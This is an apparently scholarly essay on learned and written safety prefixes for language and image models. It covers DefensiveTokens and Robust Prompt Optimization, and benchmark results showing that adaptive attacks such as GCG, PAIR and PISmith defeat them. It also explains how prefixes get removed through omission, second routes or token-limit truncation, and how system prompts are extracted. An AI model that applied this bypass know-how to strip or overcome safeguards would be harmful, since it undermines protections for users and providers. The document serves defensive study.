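Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the email contains an order to print some word instead. The model receives the request and the email as separate parts, with delimiters that mark one as instruction and the other as data. Let $x$ be this whole input, $t$ the five trained vectors and $y$ the desired response. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid [t; x])$$

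where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its weights $\theta$ frozen, assigns to the response. (Elsewhere $p$ stands for the provider's text; in this formula $t$ takes that role.) If training raises the probability of $y$ from 1% to 50%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7.

What the tokens learn depends on the pairs of $x$ and $y$. Chen and colleagues start from 51,000 ordinary instructions. They leave half of the examples unchanged and insert an injected instruction into the data of the other half, using two styles of injection equally often. The desired response never follows the injection, so for the email it is a summary. The undefended model writes these responses, which keeps them in its usual style. Chen and colleagues describe this step as crucial for preserving answer quality. The unchanged half presumably matters too, since tokens trained only on poisoned examples might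 make the model skip harmless parts of the data.

The training method comes from StruQ, an earlier defence that retrains the model's weights on the same kind of data. DefensiveTokens leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts only the token vectors, which contain about 20,000 numbers in total at 4,096 per vector. One pass through the data takes an hour on four A100 graphics processors. The provider releases the tokens with the model, and a developer who trusts the incoming data can leave them out to use the original model.

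### Hand-written and optimised injections

Chen and colleagues tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. On the largest benchmark, 31,000 cases with hand-written injections, the learned tokens lowered the average attack success rate from about 27% to 0.24%. Defences that retrain the weights brought it to between 0.20% and 0.51%. Repeating the user's task after the data, often called a sandwich defence, brought it to 11%.

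The answers were about as good with the tokens as without them. With the tokens, a judge model preferred the four models' answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo in an average of 29.7% of comparisons, almost exactly the same rate as without them.

For the optimised attack, Chen and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that adds a string of tokens to the injection and repeatedly swaps them, using gradients, to make a chosen output more likely. The attack was adaptive because the attacker knew the embeddings of the DefensiveTokens and included them when computing gradients. It succeeded in 48.8% of cases on average, compared with 95.2% without a defence.

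The 0.24% and 48.8% figures come from different benchmarks. The optimised attacks used 208 cases in which the attacker wants the response to begin with one fixed word. On those cases, hand-written injections succeeded 1.7% of the time with the tokens and 74.6% without them. Optimising the text therefore raised the success rate against the tokens from 1.7% to 48.8%.

The average also hides large differences between models. The table gives GCG success rates in per cent. It lists StruQ twice, once with all weights retrained and once with a small adapter, a set of added weights that are trained while the rest stay fixed. SecAlign is a related defence that also penalises the response the attacker wants.

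| Model | No defence | Task restated | DefensiveTokens | StruQ, adapter | StruQ, all weights | SecAlign, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 100.0 | 37.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 94.2 | 99.0 | 59.4 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7 | 100.0 | 73.6 | 65.4 | 46.2 | 64.9 |
| Average | 95.2 | 99.8 | 48.8 | 38.4 | 28.8 | 37.4 |

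On the two Llama models, optimised attacks succeeded 1% to 17% of the time after retraining and 25% to 38% of the time with the tokens. This is a larger gap than Chen and colleagues suggest when they describe their tokens as slightly weaker than retraining. On Falcon3 the tokens did better than both adapters. Full retraining did better than the tokens, but it lowered the win rate on that model from 30.7% to 25.3%. On Qwen2.5 the attack succeeded in at least 46% of cases against every defence. With 208 cases per model, the sampling error is about three points, so chance can't explain the spread. A provider who read only the Llama 3.1 results would badly misjudge how well the same recipe works on Qwen2.5.

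The tokens were also weaker on a benchmark of tool use, where injections are meant to make the model call a malicious function. The average attack success rate fell from 26.6% to 5.2%, but it was still 15.8% for Qwen2.5. The three retrained versions of that model had rates between 0.5% and 5.5%.

Retraining the weights does not guarantee protection either. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, on a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two of the DefensiveTokens researchers supervised the study. Fixed attack texts succeeded in 28.9% of cases. PISmith, an attack that trains a separate language model to break the particular defence, succeeded in 94.0%, close to the 97.9% it reached with no defence. Peng and colleagues' training method, which scores every token of a response instead of the response as a whole, reduced PISmith's success rate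 to 9.0%. These rates count a case as lost if any of ten attempts works, so they are stricter than single-attempt rates. The study covers only retrained models, so how well DefensiveTokens would resist PISmith is unknown.

### Where the tokens go and how large they are

Chen and colleagues also tried moving the tokens from the start of the input to the end. They trained and tested these versions on Llama 3.1 8B, using only hand-written attacks. Without tokens, the model's win rate was 29.1% and 69.2% of attacks succeeded. Five tokens at the start gave a win rate of 28.5% and an attack success rate of 0.5%. Five tokens at the end stopped every attack, but the win rate fell to 5.1%. The win rate was still only 10.7% with one token at the end and 14.6% with twenty.

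The perfect security score with the safety prefix at the end of the input is weak evidence of protection, because an attack counts as successful only if the response begins with the attacker's word, and a model that answers every input badly will rarely produce that word. Placing the prefix at the end, when it is trained in this way, also ruins the model's answers for honest users.

Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the start works better because tokens there can attend to everything after them, and so have more control over the output. In these models, however, later tokens attend to earlier ones. The idea is still plausible, because tokens at the start can influence how the model processes every word of the instruction and the data, whereas tokens at the end can influence only the response. But no experiment in the paper isolates this cause.

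Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) later got the opposite result in *First Token Matters*, which tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on plainly harmful user requests. They found that a signal associated with refusal drops sharply at the first token the model generates, so they trained a single token, SafeToken, to sit at that point, after the user's text. On one eight-billion-parameter model, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 37.3% to 2.2%. The same kind of token at the front of the input gave a rate of 41.9%, no better than having no token.

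The difference between the two results may come more from training settings than from the token's position. Yang and colleagues trained both versions with the settings used for the end token, including a learning rate of 0.005, and started from an ordinary word. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and started from large random vectors. When they lowered the rate to 0.01, a single token at the start also became useless, and attacks succeeded in 71.6% of cases. So Yang and colleagues may have undertrained their front token. Conversely, a rate of 0.1 may have been far too high for tokens next to the response, and Chen and colleagues mention no separate tuning for that position. SafeToken at least shows that an appended token need not ruin a model. The eight-billion-parameter model kept its score of 75.2% on one set of mathematics problems, although its score on a harder set fell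 from 40.0% to 26.7%.

The trained vectors are also much larger than those of ordinary tokens, as measured by the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's numbers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 1-norm averages 4,332 for DefensiveTokens, while for the model's ordinary tokens it averages 34 and never exceeds 47. Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that no wording could have the same effect.

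Much of that size was there before training began, however. The method starts from random numbers with a standard deviation of one, and 4,096 such numbers have an expected 1-norm of about 3,270. Training added roughly another third. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the large starting values give the optimiser more room to search. Consistent with this, attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against a single token that began as the embedding of a space, compared with 0.5% against one that began from random numbers.

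Chen and colleagues also tried to find a readable prompt by having a language model propose improvements over 150 steps. On Qwen2.5, this prompt lowered the win rate from 32.7% to 13.8% but left the success rate of hand-written attacks at 97.6%. They attribute the difference to the larger space of continuous vectors. That is plausible, but the readable prompt also came from a much cruder search without gradients, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

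The paper's conclusion limits the method to cases where the user is honest but the data is malicious, which excludes jailbreaks, data extraction and other settings in which the user is the attacker. This restriction follows from the training set, where $y$ always carries out the user's instruction. Tokens trained that way would, if anything, encourage the model to obey a harmful request. The 0.24% is therefore no evidence that the method protects a provider against harmful requests from its own users.

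### Putting the attacker into the training

Other learned controls, such as SafeToken, do target malicious users, but SafeToken's results were much weaker when requests included jailbreaks. On the same eight-billion-parameter model, GCG still succeeded in 25.3% of cases, down from 62.0%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak may stop the model from recognising the harm, while their token helps only after the model has recognised it. Work on such controls continues. *The Safety Operator* (2026), for instance, optimises safety instructions both as soft prompts and as ordinary text while trying to avoid needless refusals.

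DefensiveTokens learn from injections that never change during training. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, tried to have the attacks improve along with the defence. Their control consists of 20 ordinary tokens, and it is an appended control, since it goes after the user's text. Training treats the problem as a game. If $L(p, x)$ measures how unlikely a safe response is when the provider uses control $p$ and the user submits $x$, the aim is

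$$p^* = \arg\min_p \max_{x \in A} L(p, x)$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks the user might try. This is a minimax problem: the defender wants the text whose worst case is least bad.

Zhou and colleagues use two separate losses. The attack minimises a loss that is low when the model is likely to give the harmful answer, and the defence minimises a loss that is low when the model is likely to refuse. The two versions agree if the attack that makes the harmful answer most likely also makes refusal least likely, which will usually be roughly true.

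The algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. For each of 25 harmful requests, it prepares attacks of three kinds: a GCG string, a prompt that another language model has refined over several rounds (an attack called PAIR), and a hand-written jailbreak. The first two are made afresh against the current defensive text.
2. It keeps whichever attack makes the harmful answer most likely.
3. It then swaps tokens in the defensive text, one at a time, to make refusal more likely under that attack.

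The algorithm revises the defensive text over 500 steps, but it updates the attacks only every 50 steps, about ten times in all, because generating new ones takes a lot of computation. It takes the maximum over three candidates per request instead of over every possible input, and the hand-written candidate never changes.

In the original 2024 evaluation, Zhou and colleagues reported that their text, optimised on Llama 2, cut PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 from 50% to 6% on the JailbreakBench benchmark. On Llama 2, the success rates of all three attacks fell to zero, though none had exceeded 4% without the text. GCG's success rate fell to zero on all six models tested.

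The prefix helped less on the paper's second benchmark, HarmBench, which includes kinds of harm and attack that the training had not covered. The average attack success rate against GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. Even for PAIR, which was part of the training, the rate fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. Since both benchmarks used PAIR, the large drop on the first probably depended on that benchmark's particular requests, its scoring method, or both.

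Zhou and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, who could optimise against the finished text. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna, an older open model, rose only from 16% to 20%, and 500 steps of GCG generally failed to break the defence. But the test only measured how well the defence held against methods it was trained against, since GCG and PAIR were also the attacks used in training.

According to their theory, protection may weaken if the real attacker is stronger than the one used in training. But the printed formula adds a term that grows with the share of prompts on which the real attacker is stronger, so the guarantee would improve as attackers improved. Subtracting the term would match the explanation in the text.

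In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) then designed attacks for twelve published defences. The attacks succeeded in 96% to 98% of cases against Robust Prompt Optimization, in more than 95% against restating the user's task after untrusted text, and in every case they tried against StruQ. The twelve did not include DefensiveTokens, but these use StruQ's loss and the same kind of training data, so the 48.8% from GCG is better read as a lower bound on what a capable attacker can achieve than as an estimate.

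### Why the order of moves matters

The provider has to choose $p$ before the attacker chooses $x$. Let $S(p, x)$ be the chance that input $x$ succeeds against control $p$, and let $K$ be the attacks that the provider knew about during training. Since $K$ is only a part of all possible inputs $X$,

$$\max_{x \in K} S(p, x) \le \max_{x \in X} S(p, x).$$

Training lowers the left side, but an attacker can achieve the right side, which can be 100% even when the left side is zero. To bound the right side, a defender would need a reason to think that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Random sampling provides that reason for ordinary test data, but an attacker doesn't sample at random and will look for inputs that behave differently.

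The table uses invented numbers to separate two parts of the problem. It shows the chance that each of three inputs defeats each of two prefixes. When the provider chooses a prefix, it knows inputs 1 and 2 but not input 3.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix A | 2% | 4% | 90% |
| Prefix B | 20% | 60% | 10% |

On the known inputs, A is clearly better, with a worst case of 4% against 60%, so the provider deploys A and reports that 4% figure. The attacker then finds input 3 and succeeds 90% of the time.

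If the provider had known all three inputs, it would have chosen B and faced a worst case of 60%. Ignorance therefore costs 30 percentage points. But full knowledge still leaves the provider at 60%, because the attacker sees B and picks input 2. If the attacker had to commit first, the provider could answer inputs 1 and 2 with A and input 3 with B, and the attacker could do no better than 10%. In general,

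$$\max_x \min_p S(p, x) \le \min_p \max_x S(p, x),$$

so moving second never hurts and often helps a great deal. A fixed benchmark gives that advantage to the defender. Its attack texts are already public when researchers tune the defence, which is the reverse of what happens after deployment.

The provider could recover some of the loss by choosing a prefix at random for each request instead of using a fixed one. If it chose A with probability 37% and B otherwise, no input in the example would succeed more than about 39% of the time. That is better than either prefix alone, though a user who can retry would still soon succeed.

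*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a gap of this kind between fixed attack texts and adaptive attacks, which observe the defended system and revise the injection. Averaged over several defences on a small Qwen model, the strongest fixed attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases and the strongest adaptive one in 41.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, which may have widened the gap. However, a larger budget per case could also widen it.

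Which defence an attack adapts to also matters. *MINE* (2026) presents a filter for injected passages and tests it with an attack designed to evade that filter. It then uses the same poisoned documents to test simpler defences on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A reminder to ignore instructions in the data let 61.10% of attacks through. Restating the task let 16.28% through, or 39.77% when the surrounding text was longer. The attack was adapted only to the filter, so it was a transferred attack against the reminder and the restated task, even though the table of results appears under the heading of adaptive evaluation. Nasr and colleagues had already broken task restatement with attacks designed for it, and the 16.28% figure is not evidence that it has since become safe.

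### What a higher cost for the attacker is worth

Defenders can reply that a prefix need not stop every attack to be useful. It may be enough to make attacks too expensive. Suppose a search costs the attacker $C$, the resulting text can be used $N$ times, each use succeeds with probability $s$, and each success is worth $G$. The attack pays only if

$$N s G > C.$$

A defence can help by lowering $s$ or raising $C$, even if it never makes success impossible.

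The reply holds up well against people who write their injections by hand or copy them. DefensiveTokens lowered $s$ from 27% to 0.24% on the largest benchmark, so an attacker would have to plant over a hundred times as many texts for the same number of successes. Nasr and colleagues accept a similar argument for detectors, another defence that their attacks defeated. They think detectors can still block unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers and are useful as one part of a broader defence.

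For an attacker who optimises, $s$ falls only by about half, so the argument has to rest on $C$. According to Nasr and colleagues, a standard GCG search for a 20-token string takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each). A hosted service could notice that many requests and would probably charge for them, but someone with a copy of the model pays only for computing time. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the way that cryptography is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. That standard is right if a single successful attack does serious harm, though it is demanding for a picture of a firefighter.

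Some searches take far less effort. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets and revised its approach after each response. With default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all of the secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked them all. These models had no learned prefix like DefensiveTokens, so the result shows how little effort an attack can take without one, but not how much effort one would add. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A known secret is unusually easy to check for, and no comparably exact test exists for a violent picture or a racial stereotype.

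The argument based on attackers' effort is weakest on $N$ because, as with PromptGuard, people can share and reuse a text that defeats a fixed control. If 10,000 people reuse the result of a 256,000-query search, the search averages about 26 queries per person. Reuse is simplest for jailbreaks, since a user can submit the same words again. An injection may have to work inside many different documents, and Chen and colleagues do not report whether their optimised strings work across documents. A third party who plants text may also have to test it first on a copy of the system.

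The provider can try to limit $N$ by replacing the prefix. Training new DefensiveTokens takes an hour on four processors, so a provider could do it every night, changing the defence after an attacker has adapted to it. *CoER* (2026) instead trains a model against a continually adapting attacker, and reports a drop in adaptive attack success from 25.78% to 0.22%. Whether frequent replacement would help depends on how much one set of tokens differs from the next. Chen and colleagues trained five sets for Llama 3.1 8B, and hand-written injections succeeded against them between 1.5% and 4.2% of the time. They don't report optimised attacks across the sets, so an attack that defeats one set might work just as well on its replacement.

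## Removing the prefix

The attacks on learned prefixes left the provider's text in the input and tried to overcome it. An attacker may not need to overcome the prefix, because it has no effect if it never reaches the model. The person running the model may leave it out, a request may take a route that doesn't add it, or a length limit may cut it off.

### Omission and second routes

A person who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, controls all of its input and can leave out the prefix. The weights don't depend on it. For PromptGuard, Yuan and colleagues added rows for new tokens to Stable Diffusion's embedding table, but a program that doesn't append those tokens to the prompt never looks up the rows.

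The software may even let developers omit the prefix through a setting. Hugging Face's *SanaPipeline* documents a program that runs SANA, an open image model, and adds an instruction before the user's text. The instruction is an ordinary argument with a default value, so a developer can replace it in one line. The program also accepts text vectors computed in advance instead of a prompt, which bypasses the step that adds the instruction. SANA's instruction only asks for more visual detail, but a safety prefix in the same place would be just as easy to remove.

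A prefix on an open model therefore protects only those who want the protection, such as a school that sets up an image generator for its pupils. That is enough for DefensiveTokens, which Chen and colleagues meant to be optional, because the developer who decides whether to include them wants to protect honest users. But a prefix can't reliably restrain the person running the model, who can remove it.

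Users of a hosted service can't edit the full input, but they may be able to reach the model in several ways, such as through a website, a phone app or a programming interface. OpenAI, for example, offers its image models both directly and through a language model. If it wrote a safety rule only into the language model's instructions, the rule wouldn't apply to direct requests. A provider can prevent such gaps by adding the prefix at the last step that all routes share, immediately before the text encoder, and can check for them by sending the same test prompts through every route.

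### When the text is too long

CLIP's text encoder has room for 77 tokens. A start marker and an end marker take two positions, leaving 75 for text, and padding fills any that are unused. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeGuider* that the end marker's vector represents the meaning of the whole prompt. If the text is too long, the software usually keeps the first 75 tokens and puts the end marker after them, so its vector represents only the text that was kept.

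Suppose the provider's control has $k$ tokens and the user's text has $n$. If $n + k$ is at most 75, both fit. Otherwise, the position of the control determines which text loses tokens. The table shows what the software cuts if it joins the two texts before truncating them and the control has 20 tokens, the length of PromptSan-Suffix.

| Length of user's text | Control first | Control last |
|---|---|---|
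| 40 tokens | Nothing | Nothing |
| 60 tokens | User's last 5 tokens | Control's last 5 tokens |
| 75 tokens | User's last 20 tokens | The whole control |
| 100 tokens | User's last 45 tokens | The whole control and the user's last 25 tokens |

When the control comes before the user's text, an honest user loses the end of a long description. For example, a long description of a fire crew that ends with "in 1910" may produce a modern crew. If the control is at the end instead, a long description removes the protection, whether or not the user intended it.

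A shorter control is safer, but a long prompt can still cut off part of it. PromptGuard's four vectors would all fit after a user's text of up to 71 tokens, but a 73-token text would leave room for only two. If the political vector was one of the two lost, PromptGuard would lose almost all its protection against political images, because the other three vectors had little effect on them in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

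The provider can avoid the loss by reserving room. The software first shortens the user's text to $75 - k$ tokens and only then adds the control. For an appended control, the difference is between

$$[x;\, p]_{1:75} \qquad \text{and} \qquad [x_{1:75-k};\, p],$$

where the subscripts give the tokens that the software keeps. The left-hand version can lose $p$, and the right-hand version can't. The price is a lower limit for everyone: 55 tokens with a 20-token control, or 71 with PromptGuard.

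The provider has to count tokens with the encoder's own vocabulary, because an unfamiliar word may take several tokens. The image-generation service Sogni tells its users that a Stable Diffusion prompt has room for about 75 words, but its *Prompt Length Token Limits* gives the example of "reddog", which might be split into "red" and "dog". A limit of 55 words would therefore not reliably leave 20 tokens free, especially if the prompt contains many invented words.

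That help page also shows how a length limit can combine with the problem of second routes. It lists a limit of 77 tokens for images generated on the user's device or on the slower of two networks, and 750 for the faster network. If Sogni appended a safety control to a 200-token prompt without reserving room for it, the slow network would cut the control off but the fast one would not, so a provider that tested only the fast network would miss the problem.

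Some software reports when it cuts a prompt. In the Hugging Face post *The following part of your input was truncated*, gebaltso quotes a warning that CLIP can handle only 77 tokens. Modular's *PromptTooLongError* instead describes an error that stops the program and gives the prompt's length and the limit. An error is better for a safety control, because a warning may sit unread in a log. However, Modular suggests that a developer's code could respond to the error by shortening the prompt and trying again, which would remove an appended control unless the code shortened only the user's part.

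Newer image models accept much longer prompts. Sogni allows 6,000 characters for Qwen-Image and 32,000 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2, and Hugging Face's SANA program allows 300 tokens by default. Some models combine an encoder that takes short prompts with one that takes longer ones. The workaround in gebaltso's post sends text to both CLIP and a T5 encoder with a 512-token limit. A control at the end of a 200-token prompt would then reach the image model through T5 but not through CLIP, which would probably weaken the control without removing it.

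People who use the older models have also found ways around the limit. When kun1017 (2025) asked on Hugging Face's forum how to enter longer prompts, a reply recommended programs written by other users. Such programs usually split the text into pieces and encode each piece separately. A prefix is then only in the first piece, so it doesn't affect how the encoder processes the later ones. The prefix can still compete with the user's words for the image model's attention, but it no longer changes the vectors of most of those words.

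### Deleting a prompt that adds bias

Removing the provider's prompt does harm only if the prompt was helping. Park and colleagues (December 2025, later revised) deleted the default system prompts of image models and found that these prompts had contributed to demographic bias.

The study used 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail, 256 at each. The simplest prompts name only an occupation, such as "a botanist". The second level adds one attribute ("young botanist"), and the third also adds an activity ("a young botanist is talking with friends"). For the most detailed level, a language model expanded the plain occupations into long descriptions. Each of eight image models generated ten pictures per prompt, or 10,240 pictures per model. Four of the models (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) use a language model to encode the text. The other four, two versions each of Stable Diffusion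 3.5 and FLUX.1, use older encoders.

A vision-language model judged the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in the pictures. Park and colleagues left out any attribute the prompt specified, so a "male accountant" counted towards the scores for age, ethnicity and appearance but not gender.

On average, the models with a language-model encoder were more biased at every level of detail. The encoder may not be the cause, because the models also differ in size and training data. The ranking depends on the judge. When GPT-4o judged the pictures, FLUX.1 Kontext, one of the older designs, scored 0.886 and SANA 1.5 scored 0.859, where a higher score means more bias.

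Deleting the system prompt is a cleaner test, since everything else stays the same. Park and colleagues first measured its effect on the text vectors. For an occupation with vector $o$, they calculated

$$B(o) = \cos(g_m, o) - \cos(g_f, o),$$

where $g_m$ is the average vector of six words such as "man" and "his", and $g_f$ is the average for the corresponding female words. A positive value means that the occupation lies closer to the male words. Without the system prompt, the values moved closer to zero. The similarities that they report in the text show the same pattern: 0.712 for male and 0.682 for female with the system prompt, and 0.705 and 0.692 without it. The gap shrank from 0.030 to 0.013, although the similarities themselves barely changed.

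They also used the language model to turn these internal vectors back into text. With the default prompt, the text often contained words like "he" or "woman" even though the user had named only an occupation. Such words were much rarer without the default prompt. This may be partly because SANA's default prompt asks for an enhanced description, and it's hard to describe a person at length in English without using "his" or "her". Without that instruction, the model may just write less about the person.

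The decoded text and the finished pictures agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that assumptions from text processing carry over into the image. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. If gender were the only attribute, and the texts and pictures each showed men 80% of the time, two unrelated sets would agree in 68% of cases ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). Park and colleagues also acknowledge that the image model never receives the decoded text, which they use only as a probe.

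Deleting the prompt and measuring bias in the images gives better evidence of cause, and the effect was small. Average bias on Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5 fell in every comparison that Park and colleagues report, usually by less than 2%. The results for gender were less consistent. On SANA 1.5, deleting the prompt raised gender bias from 0.906 to 0.916 on the new set of prompts but lowered it from 0.933 to 0.899 on TIBET, an older benchmark.

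Deleting the system prompt also made the pictures slightly more varied, in ways that could include pose, clothing and background as well as demographics. Park and colleagues measured this with CLIP similarity, where a lower value means more variety. On SANA 1.5, similarity fell from 0.871 to 0.836 for bare occupations but stayed at 0.867 for long descriptions. On Qwen-Image, it fell from 0.895 to 0.882 for bare occupations and rose from 0.934 to 0.939 for long descriptions. This makes sense if the system prompt mainly fills in what the user leaves open, since a long description leaves little to fill in.

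Accuracy dropped slightly. For bare occupations, the CLIP score between prompt and picture fell from 0.277 to 0.272 on Qwen-Image and from 0.275 to 0.269 on SANA 1.5.

The four default prompts that Park and colleagues print are requests for detail, for a focus on objects and their relationships, or simply for high-quality images. None mentions demographics or safety. An engineer who adds such a prompt for better pictures may get more stereotyped ones as a side effect, and a user who deletes it loses no protection against stereotypes. The study did not delete a prompt written to prevent harm, so this finding doesn't extend to that case. A provider has to measure the effect of removal for each prompt, and can do so easily by generating the same pictures with and without it.

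### Writing a new system prompt for each request

Park and colleagues' remedy, FairPro, replaces the default system prompt instead of deleting it. For each request, the language model that already serves as the encoder receives the user's prompt and fixed instructions to consider what stereotypes the original system prompt might produce, then write a better system prompt. The encoder then processes the user's unchanged prompt under the new system prompt to produce the text vectors for the image model. For "a female data engineer", the new system prompt should keep the engineer female and leave her age and ethnicity open.

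The table gives the average bias over all four levels of detail, with the default prompt, with no system prompt and with FairPro.

| Model | Default | Deleted | FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |

FairPro reduces bias several times as much as deleting the prefix does, but most of the bias remains. It mainly reduces gender and ethnicity bias. Age bias on Qwen-Image fell only from 0.978 to 0.958, and with a different division into age groups, overall bias on that model barely changed (0.728 to 0.727). The choice of model affects bias more than the choice of prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had a bias score of 0.748 without any fairness intervention, while SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image scored 0.806 and 0.853 even with FairPro.

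Writing the new prompt takes about 1.6 seconds, compared with roughly 35 seconds to generate a picture on Qwen-Image and 7 on SANA 1.5. FairPro barely changed the score on GenEval, which tests whether the picture contains the requested objects in the right arrangement. The score fell from 0.877 to 0.874 on Qwen-Image and from 0.785 to 0.784 on SANA 1.5. But on SANA 1.5, the CLIP score for bare occupations fell from 0.275 to 0.262, about twice the loss from deleting the system prompt. Park and colleagues ran each experiment once with fixed random seeds, so it's unclear how much these numbers would vary.

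The comparisons suggest that FairPro works because it adapts to the request. A fixed fairness prompt increased bias on SANA 1.5 from 0.857 to 0.872, and also increased it on Qwen-Image. Bias on SANA 1.5 fell only to 0.842 when the language model wrote a fairness prompt without seeing the request, compared with 0.746 when it could see the request.

FairPro is as easy to remove as the prompt it replaces, since anyone who runs the model can skip the extra step. It also gives the user some influence over the provider's instruction, because the language model writes that instruction partly from the user's words. This is harmless when the user wants a picture of a botanist, but a provider that used the same method against unsafe content would have to test whether users could steer the instruction.

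### What secrecy adds

A provider can try to keep a prefix secret on a hosted service, but it can't hide the prefix from someone who holds the model and its template. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) write in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that most language model developers keep their system prompts confidential. The reasons include protecting trade secrets, preventing prompt injection and making it harder for users to find and get around safety measures. People still extract system prompts and publish collections of them.

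Secrecy does make some attacks harder. Attacks that optimise a text with gradients generally need the model's weights, the prompt template and the details of the defence, as Chen and colleagues point out. Their own test gave the attacker those details, so its results don't depend on secrecy. Someone who doesn't know the prefix has to find an input that works against many possible prefixes. If $S(p, x)$ is again the chance that input $x$ defeats prefix $p$, and the attacker has only a rough idea of which $p$ is in use, then

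$$\max_x \mathbb{E}_p\, S(p, x) \le \mathbb{E}_p \max_x S(p, x).$$

The left side is the best the attacker can do with one input chosen without knowing the prefix, and the right side is the attacker's average result after learning the prefix. The difference is how much keeping the prefix secret protects against a single attempt.

In the earlier example with the invented prefixes A and B, a single retry is enough to cancel that value. Input 3 defeated A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while input 2 defeated A 4% of the time and B 60%. An attacker who thinks A and B equally likely does best with input 3, which succeeds 50% of the time on average. One who knows the prefix picks the better input each time and averages 75%, so secrecy lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points. But if the attacker who doesn't know the prefix can try input 3 and then, after a failure, input 2, the chance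 of at least one success is about 77%, slightly higher than the informed attacker's 75% with one attempt.

Keeping a fixed prefix secret helps most against planted injections and much less against a user who can keep trying. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the key, but a fixed prefix makes a poor key. It is the same for every request, and when it is written in plain words, it is often easy to guess from the provider's published rules. A prefix that stops working as soon as people can read it was already weak against anyone patient enough to try inputs until one gets past it.

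Disclosing a prefix makes it easier to work around, but it also lets outsiders check what the prefix does and whether it is still there. xAI publishes edits to the system prompts of its chatbot Grok, and Neumann and colleagues used these to trace several changes within one week of July 2025. On 9 July, xAI deleted a line that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and on 12 July it added a similar line. If the prompt had been secret, users might have noticed that the answers had changed but could not have told whether xAI had edited the prompt or replaced the model.

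## Order and distance between the prefix and the user's text

A provider's text can reach the model in full and still have little effect. Its influence depends on whether it comes before or after the user's text and on how long the user's text is.

### Causal attention in CLIP

Most language models use causal attention: when the network updates a token's vector, it draws on that token and earlier ones, never on later ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for how well token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key, the weights are

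$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i,$$

and zero for every later token. CLIP's text encoder has the same restriction, although it receives the whole prompt at once. *TextBoost* (2024), a method for teaching image models new concepts, is designed around it, so that a new word leaves the vectors of the words before it unchanged.

The restriction applies in every layer. For a provider's text $p$ of $k$ tokens and a user's text $x$ of $n$ tokens, it follows that

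$$E([p; x])_{1:k} = E(p)_{1:k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad E([x; p])_{1:n} = E(x)_{1:n},$$

where $E$ is the encoder and the subscripts say which vectors to compare. The left-hand equation means that a prefix has the same vectors whatever the user asks for. It can't push harder when the request mentions blood than when it mentions a fire engine. Any such difference has to arise in the user's tokens, which can take up more or less of the prefix. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) gives the example "a cat and a dog", where some of the cat gets mixed into the vector for "dog". Information builds up from the start of the prompt in this way, which favours earlier words, and a prefix comes before all the others.

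The right-hand equation describes an appended control. The control's vectors depend on the whole request, so they can differ between a violent prompt and a harmless one. But "firefighter" and the user's other words keep exactly the vectors they would have had without protection. The image model attends to those vectors too, so the control has to outweigh them.

PromptGuard's appended vectors show that a control placed after the user's text can often still affect the picture. The end marker may explain part of this, since it comes last and draws on both the request and the control. *Padding Tone* (2025), a study of what each part of the text input contributes to the picture, replaced every vector except the end marker's with vectors from an empty prompt. The CLIP score fell only from 0.33 to 0.31 on Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 on SDXL, so a control that shifts this one vector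 can presumably change much of the picture. But the scores may overstate the end marker's importance, because CLIP was trained to match that vector with images, and a detail missing from the vector would barely affect the score.

Padding could also let an appended control influence more of the encoder's output. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that CLIP's encoder doesn't block attention between padding and text, so the padding vectors can absorb information from the prompt. Suppose a provider appends four tokens to a five-token request. With the start and end markers, that leaves 66 of CLIP's 77 positions for padding, and the control can influence 71 vectors: its own four, the end marker's and all the padding. A 71-token request leaves no room for padding, so the control can influence only five vectors.

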